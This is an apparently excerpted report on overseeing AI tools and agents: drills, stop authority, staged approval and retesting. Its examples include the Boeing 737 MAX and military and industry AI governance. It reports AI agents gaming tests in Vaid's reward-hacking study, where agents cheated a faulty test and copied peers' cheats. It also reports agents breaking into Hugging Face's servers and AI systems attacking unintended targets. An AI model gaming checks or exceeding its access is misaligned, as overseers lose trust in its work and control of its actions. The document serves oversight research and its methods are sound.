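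Before the restart, somebody has to find the cause of the fault and enter the flights the planner arranged by hand, or the tool may assign the same helicopter twice. The headquarters can then run the tool as a shadow trial for an hour. Preferably, someone who is not under pressure to clear the backlog should approve the restart.

### Why monitors take over late

*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises work by Kaber and Endsley that compared ten levels of automation. People performed best at low to intermediate levels and recovered less well from failures at higher ones, but fully manual work increased their workload.

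In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by how much of the work the automation did, from gathering and analysing information to recommending and carrying out decisions. As automation did more, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to return to manual control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* calls this pattern the "lumberjack effect", by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

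The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. For the headquarters, this suggests that replacing a weather display with a tool that proposes flights is riskier than improving the display. But the experiments predate current AI tools, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Just as people are more likely to miss faults in proposals when those faults are rare, they get worse at catching a system's failures as the system becomes more reliable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the "automation conundrum".

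In a 2017 study of automated driving, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when the car prompted them, in non-emergency conditions. The median time was between four and seven seconds, depending on whether the driver had been reading, but individual times ranged from about two seconds to about 26. A designer who allowed ten seconds because the median was six would leave some drivers without enough time. These drivers also already knew how to drive on a motorway. A duty officer who has to discover the problem without a prompt and then work out where six helicopters are will need much longer, so organisations should measure their own takeover times rather than rely on these.

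### Which skills fade

People who rarely do a task by hand may lose some of the skill, and some parts fade more than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

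A drill for planners should test more than whether they remember the form for ordering a flight. For example, evaluators can take away the tool's map and ask the planners which helicopters will need fuel in the next hour.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done *without* AI before and after its introduction. Within months, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

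The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The finding is still a good reason for an organisation to record how well its staff do a task before it introduces a tool. Without that baseline, it could not tell whether a poor result in a later drill reflected lost skill or a task that staff never did well.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

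Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after pilots responded to a failure differently from how Boeing had assumed they would. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

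According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing followed federal guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" against the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure. Boeing therefore classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

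Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so they saw the trim wheel turn, felt the forces and noticed the nose drop. It did not simulate the sensor fault that triggered MCAS on the real flights. That fault also shook the captain's control column, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

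Three crews met this failure, and each responded differently:

- On the flight before the first crash, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut the power. The captain restored it, the problem returned almost immediately, and the captain cut it again. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.
- The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, faced more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes. They countered each one until the last few.
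- The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did cut the power, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling. Flight data suggest that power was back on about half a minute before impact. Five seconds after two brief attempts to raise the nose electrically, MCAS pushed it down again.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's guideline assumed a response time of four seconds, and that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years before the crashes. Boeing kept the assumption despite this evidence.

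The manual fallback also failed. Ethiopia's investigators reported in 2019 that the first officer tried the hand-operated trim and said it was not working. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to cut power to the electric trim and leave it off. That advice helps only if the crew can move the stabiliser by hand at their current speed.

The first crash also involved a failure in returning the aircraft to service. After the earlier flight, the captain told an engineer about three kinds of alert, but Indonesia's investigators later found that nobody had recorded in the aircraft's log that the control column had shaken continuously or that the crew had used the cut-out procedure. The next crew took over an aircraft with the same fault, without knowing what had saved the previous flight.

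Drills alone would not have made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor at a time. But the case suggests that a good drill should inject the cause of a failure, with all its alarms and side effects. For the helicopter tool, organisers should corrupt the weather feed and let every related warning go off, instead of only changing one proposal on the screen.

### Exercises for AI incidents

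The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI incident tabletop exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from agencies and industry, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Hosts AI-based Tabletop Exercise* (2024). Participants worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system in three modules. FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that one aim was to establish a common vocabulary among companies with different levels of experience.

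That was a sensible aim for a first event. Four hours shared among 50 people gives each person less than five minutes to speak. That is enough time to discover that two companies define "incident" differently, but not to find out whether either company could stop an incident.

A second tabletop exercise tested a draft playbook for sharing information and coordinating the response. The participants included AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were introducing AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. Testing a draft is better than a general discussion because participants can point to the line that fails. CISA has released the first scenario and the objectives, but the objectives are to "explore", "examine", "identify" and "assess", and they have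 no pass marks. A stricter follow-up would be to call the playbook's contacts at three in the morning and time how long each takes to answer.

Financial authorities are now planning similar events. G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI in October 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). Officials had not announced a date by the middle of that month (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*). Large US banks have been planning how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large AI-related attack, but Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, found it unclear how far the federal government has planned for such a crisis.

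Quantum Dawn VIII, a financial exercise that was not about AI, is a more demanding model. SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, put more than 1,000 participants through a three-day scenario. *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report*, by Protiviti, a consultancy that worked on the exercise, describes a severe hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a central piece of market infrastructure and a state-sponsored cyberattack, all at once. Combining failures is useful because a fallback may depend on something that has also failed. A bank that plans to replace its AI agents with staff at another site should test that plan with the link to the site down.

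### What AI developers say about their drills

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised that an internal advisory group would call for safety drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year, to build the company's "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. The drills were also meant to address how to stress-test the response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". This objective is unusually good because stopping a major system is expensive and the people who order it may expect blame.

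Later documents put less emphasis on rehearsal. The accountability section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers outside evaluation, stress tests of safeguards and expert opinions, but not drills. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes an incident response plan covering triage, investigation, containment and reporting, with a retrospective "if needed", but mentions no exercises. OpenAI may hold drills without publicising them, but a written plan alone is weak evidence that people can carry it out.

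The company then had a real emergency in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen some early warning signs in late May, and that some signs should have triggered an earlier response. As a helicopter drill, this would be a case where someone noticed the problem but the warning did not lead to a stop. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

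OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some research work that could run code or reach the internet, restored a more limited way of running code, and then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August many tasks were still on hold. Restarting in stages is good practice, and this case is in one respect more convincing than a drill because the company bore real costs and delays.

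OpenAI has also set a time limit for investigating alerts. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule handles uncertainty well because the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe. The response may still be slow, because OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause anything. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger automatic shutdown, which would remove this delay but make false alarms more disruptive.

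The 30-minute rule is specific enough to test. OpenAI could plant an alert on a holiday night, check whether the run stops within 30 minutes, and publish how often its teams meet the limit.

Anthropic made a more general promise in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at both companies have also been rehearsing for a different problem, the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. Such planning may help a company survive a crisis, but it is not evidence that the company can stop a system in time.

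### How good the evidence is

Unclear authority to stop is a recurring problem in different kinds of organisations. The delay it caused in the helicopter drill was planned, but OpenAI had to clarify its rules after a real incident, and London's ambulance service took more than a day to abandon its failing dispatch method in 1992. Banks may have a similar weakness. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) cites a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in the result. The figure gives banks a reason to check their own arrangements, but it is not a reliable estimate for the industry.

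Fallback failures are also well documented, including the ambulance service's standby server and the hand-operated trim on the Ethiopian flight. But these cases come from inquiries into disasters, and there is often no inquiry when a fallback works, so they cannot show how often fallbacks fail.

There is less evidence on missing contacts. CISA designed its tabletop exercises partly to find gaps in who tells whom, but it has not published how many it found. The main reason to check phone numbers is that it takes little effort.

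There is even less evidence that AI incident drills help people respond faster or better in a real emergency. To test this, an organisation could give half its shifts regular drills and the other half only the written procedure, then surprise both with a failure that neither has practised.

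## Deciding how much authority to grant and when to test again

In the forged-request drill, the headquarters took 23 minutes to stop a flight that left after 15. People who agree that this was a failure may still disagree about what to do with the tool. The pilots may want it switched off, the planners may think an up-to-date phone list is enough, and the commander who paid for it may point out that it worked well all week. The headquarters needs a way to use such findings to decide what the tool may do, who supervises it and for how long.

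### From findings to a decision

Soon after an exercise, participants and evaluators hold an after-action review to discuss what they had planned, what happened, why, and what to change. Evaluators should bring a timeline built from the logs, because people remember busy nights badly. An officer may remember rejecting a flight as soon as the closure notice arrived, when the log shows that the notice arrived at 21:14 and the rejection came at 21:33. The group can then find out what kept the officer busy for those 19 minutes. Junior staff should speak before their commander does, or they may just agree with the commander's version.

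Each fix that comes out of the review needs an owner, a deadline and a test, all of which "improve communication" lacks. A complete fix would be "By Friday, the operations chief gives duty officers the authority to stop the tool, and we repeat the drill within two weeks." The repeat drill should use new faults, since the crew already knows the old ones.

The review is a poor place to decide how much authority the tool gets. People who took part know the reason for every mistake and can easily treat a good reason as an excuse. Someone who did not take part should compare the results with the criteria that the headquarters fixed beforehand. For example, if officers rejected 43 of 46 bad proposals, their 93 per cent rate would be above the 90 per cent target, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as low as 84 per cent. Setting a pass mark of 45 out of 46 in advance would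 avoid an argument over whether that result was good enough. The headquarters should also count any criterion the exercise did not test as unmet.

The approval should name the task, the conditions and the dates. It might read, "Until 31 March, the tool may propose daytime supply flights between the three permanent bases, provided its weather data is less than ten minutes old." An approval "for operational use" would also cover night flights and flights carrying casualties, which the exercise may not have included.

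### Army Cyber Command's board

US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, has publicly described how it makes such decisions about AI agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, about ten people who build and train agents. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* outlines the process that Eubank, the head of the command, described in August. Each agent gets one of the human cyber force's work roles, with a job qualification record. The task force trains the agent, sends it on a mission while a human watches, and retrains it if it makes a mistake. Agents start in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and the task force lets them into the Army's real network only over time, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

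*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that by October, staff were watching agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board within the command was deciding which agents could work unsupervised. Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop, so the board had apparently not yet let any agent work unsupervised. In August he had said that the command's leaders met every day to set limits and to ask whether a human or an agent should answer for a given risk. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, no agent could accept a risk on its own behalf.

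This structure is sensible because the board grants authority for particular tasks, agents start with very little of it, and the command says it loosens the limits step by step. Treating agents like new human operators also lets the Army use its existing standards. But a qualification record written for people probably has the same gaps as the air traffic exam, so the board should also test basic abilities such as noticing a frozen screen.

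If staff watch an agent do 200 tasks, find a mistake and retrain the agent, those 200 tasks are evidence about the version before retraining. The correction may also have made the agent worse at something else. The board should therefore restart the task count after each retraining, or at least have the agent repeat a fixed set of tasks.

The command will find it hard to keep a human in the loop for everything. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days work that took a support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If a careful check takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, a reviewer needs 25 working days to check two days of output. The command must either hire many more reviewers or check only some of the output, and if it checks only some, how it chooses what to check matters a great deal.

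The public accounts do not include the board's criteria, its membership or the conditions under which an agent would lose its permission. Eubank's statement in October that no agent had strayed is reassuring, but its value depends on how many tasks the agents had done and what counts as straying. The command may have good reasons to keep error rates secret, but it could still publish its rule for withdrawing permission, since an adversary would learn little from it.

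### One task, from approving everything to checking a sample

The helicopter headquarters could use a similar board and set its numbers first. In this invented example, it wants the AI tool to order routine supply flights, about 30 a day, without asking the duty officer. A minor error wastes a flight or delays a delivery, and a serious one could hurt someone or destroy an aircraft.

| Part of the approval | Rule |
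|---|---|
| Task | Supply flights between three permanent bases, without passengers |
| Conditions | Daylight, weather data less than ten minutes old, a qualified duty officer on shift |
| Starting point | The officer approves every flight, and a second person later checks each proposal without seeing the officer's answer |
| Threshold for sampled review | No serious error in 3,000 proposals in a row, and officers stop the tool in time in all of 29 surprise drills |
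| Sampled review | The tool orders the flights, and separate software picks one in five at random for a full check |
| Triggers for an immediate return to full approval | One serious error, one failed drill, a gap in the log, or a change to the tool's model or permissions |
| Trigger for a return while staff investigate | Three minor errors in the last 100 checks |
| Expiry | 90 days after the board's decision |

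At 30 flights a day, the 3,000 proposals take 100 days, which will seem slow to anyone who has seen the tool do well for a month. Even a perfect record over 3,000 proposals only shows that serious errors probably occur less than once in 1,000 proposals, which could still mean one a month. The headquarters therefore needs protection that does not depend on the reviewers, such as software that blocks any flight to a closed site and pilots who are free to refuse.

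Sampled review prevents few errors by itself. Suppose the tool gets worse and 5 per cent of its flights have minor errors. If staff check six flights a day and recognise every error they see, they have a 26 per cent chance of finding a bad flight on the first day and an 88 per cent chance within a week. By the end of that week, the tool will have ordered about ten bad flights. That may be acceptable when the flights carry spare parts, but not when they carry casualties, so sampling suits tasks where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

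The threshold of three minor errors is a compromise. If the tool's true rate of minor errors is 0.5 per cent, a run of 100 checks has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching three. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the chance is 88 per cent. A threshold of one would catch the deterioration sooner, but a tool with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would still reach it in about 39 per cent of such runs, and officers would soon see the return to full approval as a nuisance.

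The separate software should pick flights to check only after the tool has issued the order, so that the tool cannot treat those flights differently. Checkers also need a record of the information the tool had at the time. An Army solicitation for cybersecurity agents similarly requires a "complete and automated audit trail" for every action, DefenseScoop reported.

Only the board can extend the tool's authority, but any duty officer should be able to reduce it without giving a reason. Officers also need time for the work they take back. Approving 30 flights at two minutes each takes an hour a day, and if the headquarters has filled that hour with other duties, officers will hesitate to reduce the tool's authority.

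### What weakens the decision

A board can decide well only if it knows what others have learned. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the US Department of Defense had held 12 Global Information Dominance Experiments, and individual units ran their own series. The organisers often gathered lessons, but the department had not shared them widely. The experiments also had no common vocabulary or guidance. Officers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that the lack of written guidelines made their approach hard for others to copy. GAO recommended that the department set up a way to consolidate and share lessons internally, and the department agreed.

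Poor sharing is particularly harmful to oversight because oversight failures are rare and embarrassing, so they are usually shared less readily than successes. If one headquarters finds that its officers stop reading proposals after the third hour of a shift, every other headquarters with the same tool should hear about it.

The auditors also had to rely largely on the organisers for evidence of success. US Central Command said that techniques from one experiment had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. The XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day during a real operation, and its officers believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. That would mean one target every 17 seconds instead of every 26 minutes, and giving each two minutes of human review would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. GAO's account includes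 no figures on how many of the targets were wrong.

The people who run an experiment usually want it to succeed, and they choose which numbers to publish. After DASH 3, for example, the Air Force released only the best tool's score. Even honest people can bias results this way, but a sponsor can guard against it by having an outside team plant the faults, score the answers and report directly to whoever makes the decision.

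The Pentagon now has fewer people for independent testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to its office for operational test and evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to Congress. The office was to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, and lose its contractor support. In his memo, Hegseth called some of its functions redundant, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services keep their own test organisations, and the Army's was frank about the limits of its Next Generation Command and Control tests, but these organisations answer to the service that wants the system. AI agents that need retesting after every significant change will also create more work for independent testers.

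### The case for speed

Advocates of faster fielding argue that delay also causes harm. After the Army's tabletop in April 2026, Eubank said that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic against AI attackers, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued that AI was already good at detecting intrusions and that agents now had to act on them. If an intruder needs two minutes to spread from one computer to the rest of a network, even a careful approval process that takes five minutes is too slow to stop it.

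Pugh also said that the Army could not wait through long acquisition pipelines. The threat is changing while the paperwork is processed, and Eubank said that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. In his view, an Army that uses AI only to assist people will fall further behind than it realises (both are quoted in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division is testing the Army's new command software, said that building a complicated system and then taking it all apart for a security scan "would take forever", so teams scan new software continuously as they add it (Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).

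Miller, writing from within the testing profession, points out that formal tests often come too late to influence a system's design. A small, early trial of a rough version may therefore improve oversight more than a thorough trial of a finished product that nobody is willing to change.

These arguments are strongest for actions that are urgent and easy to undo. An agent that disconnects one suspicious laptop for ten minutes does little harm if it is wrong. The arguments are much weaker when an agent acts on somebody else's computers. According to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), the same command is developing ECHOTRIBBLE, a platform for agents that would navigate networks by themselves and "neutralize" targets, mainly on offensive missions. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development,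 told Biddle that such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems had already attacked targets they were not supposed to.

Pugh has suggested that human involvement might vary with the situation, with more risk acceptable in a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank wants a "continuum" of acceptable risk. This could work if each point on the continuum requires separate approval and its own tests, and if commanders rehearse operating at each point in peacetime under a heavy load. Otherwise, agents would have the most freedom in conditions where nobody had tested them.

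### Four groups of assumptions that agents weaken

Even a careful board has to assume that an agent will behave in service much as it did in the test. Richard and colleagues examined this assumption in their August 2026 review of military test practice. They took 240 practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, interviewed about a dozen specialists, and sorted the eight assumptions they found into four groups.

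| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections well enough to choose representative tests | Invent actions, choose its own sources and acquire new tools |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, results stay valid until someone changes the system, and its goal stays the same | Produce different plans, build up memories and reorder its priorities |
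| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Pass free-form text to other agents, which interpret it in their own way |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to step in | Work faster and in more places than one person can follow |

Specifiability matters because nobody can test every case, so testers normally divide cases into classes and try a few from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes to move two military units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other protects the main force, which is due to advance an hour after the proposed move. A tester who puts both moves in the class "unit reassignments" and tries only the first will learn nothing about the dangerous one.

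Their example of retained memory is an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of surrounding ships and aircraft. At each handover between officers, the agent passes on sensor reports and its inferences from them without marking which is which. Suppose it guessed on Monday that a radar contact was a fishing boat. By Thursday, three officers have inherited that guess as part of the picture. The software version has not changed, so under current practice nobody has a reason to test the agent again.

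An agent's plans also vary when nothing has changed. An agent that plans in many steps uses the result of each step in the next, so a small early difference can grow. Two staffs may give the same agent the same problem and receive different plans, although neither made a mistake. A board that has seen one good plan has therefore seen only one of many possible plans, and it needs to know how bad the worst of them are. Testers can find out by running the same task many times from the same starting memory.

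Agents can fail in combination even when each works on its own. In another of the review's examples, one agent plans supplies, another strikes and a third intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces, so they cannot be carried out together. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to one another. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone.

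The review makes a strong argument about what current tests leave out, but it does not measure how often agents fail as a result. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods in public documents, so classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these weaknesses.

Richard and colleagues left supervisability unassessed partly because it requires studies with human participants and partly because it depends on stability. An officer who accepts 95 per cent of an agent's proposals is trusting it about the right amount if 95 per cent are good and too much if only 70 per cent are. If the agent's quality drifts from month to month, evaluators have no fixed standard for judging the officer. Richard and colleagues call this the largest gap in the evidence. Seeded faults can partly fill it, because evaluators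 know which proposals are bad whatever the agent's overall quality, but the result applies only to the crew and the version of the agent tested.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides direct evidence that tests of single agents can mislead. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In each task, an agent had to write a program that would pass several tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

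When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An evaluator who tested the agents only one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they could cheat in teams.

Some of the cheating came from the wording of the instructions rather than the influence of other agents. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions and left the record empty, only 4 of 68 did. A small change in how an organisation words an agent's instructions can therefore matter as much as a change in the software.

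Rejecting a cheat did not stop cheating from spreading to other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When one cheater was present, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. But once the record included an accepted cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning.

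Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The habit also did not always last: when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models differed widely too. After one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 44 to 96 per cent for one OpenAI model and from 17 to 58 per cent for another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

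US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above the services' cyber forces, is building infrastructure that lets it swap one AI model for another regardless of supplier, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This protects it against losing a supplier, but because models differ, a swap could turn a group of agents that report problems into one that copies bad solutions.

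Army Cyber Command has planned a whole cyber protection team made up of agents, so its board should test the agents as a team as well as individually. Evaluators could plant a forbidden shortcut in the shared record and count how many agents copy it. When reviewers reject an action in live work, they should remove it from the record that other agents read and keep a copy for human investigators. Vaid did not test this remedy but found that agents that saw only honest work rarely cheated.

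### When to test again

Every approval should have an expiry date because some changes happen without anyone declaring them. The agent builds up memories, staff develop shortcuts and experienced officers leave. If the headquarters has 12 duty officers who each serve for a year, about three of them will be new after 90 days. The original exercise results would then describe a different crew, which is a reasonable basis for the 90-day limit in the example above. A task that changes more slowly could have a longer limit.

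If the date arrives without a new decision, the tool should automatically go back to full approval. If its old authority continues by default, a busy board will keep postponing the review. Richard and colleagues also recommend naming someone to take responsibility for the uncertainty that tests cannot remove. For the helicopter tool, this could be the operations chief, who would have to explain to the board why the evidence is still good enough.

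Other retests should follow a change. The headquarters could match the size of each test to the change:

| What has changed | What to repeat before restoring the tool's authority |
|---|---|
| The AI model or its instructions | Recorded requests, seeded faults with a crew, and a stop drill |
| A tool, data source or permission | Attempts to exceed the new permission, and faults in the new data |
| The group of agents | A test of the whole group, with a bad result planted in the shared record |
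| The officers' screen, staffing or procedures | Seeded faults with a crew, and a stop drill |
| Nothing that anyone has declared | A regular comparison with a frozen copy |

Richard and colleagues describe the frozen-copy method. The organisation keeps a copy of the agent as it was at approval, with the same model, settings and starting memory, and regularly gives it a sample of the requests the live agent receives. If the live agent starts to rank one unit's requests lower and the frozen copy does not, the live agent's memory is a likely cause. Both versions vary from run to run, so evaluators first have to measure how much two identical copies differ, and then run each request several times.

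A short repeat exercise might take half a day. Software first replays 200 recorded requests and lists every answer that differs from before. Two crews then review a mix of proposals that includes 30 seeded faults, and the white cell finishes with one surprise stop drill. This is enough to reveal a large change. If the crews used to catch 95 per cent of faults and now catch 70 per cent, they will probably miss about nine of the 30 instead of one or two. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent would probably go unnoticed, so the headquarters should also add up the results of successive repeats and look for a slow decline.

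Advocates of speed are right that half a day is too long for an urgent security patch. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a partial solution from medical regulators, who can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for a limited range of future changes. The headquarters could likewise agree that patches that don't change the model, the permissions or the screen need only the automatic replay, and install them the same day. Larger updates could wait for a monthly exercise, unless the old version has become more dangerous than an untested new one.

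Nobody yet knows how much an agent's behaviour has to change before the organisation should test it again. Richard and colleagues list this as a primary open question. Until there is better evidence, a headquarters has to set its thresholds by judgement, but it can improve them by recording every retest, including those that found nothing. If ten software updates in a row change no answers and one new data source changes 30, the headquarters has reason to use its next half-day of testing on new data sources. Sharing the record would let other headquarters with the same tool use it too.
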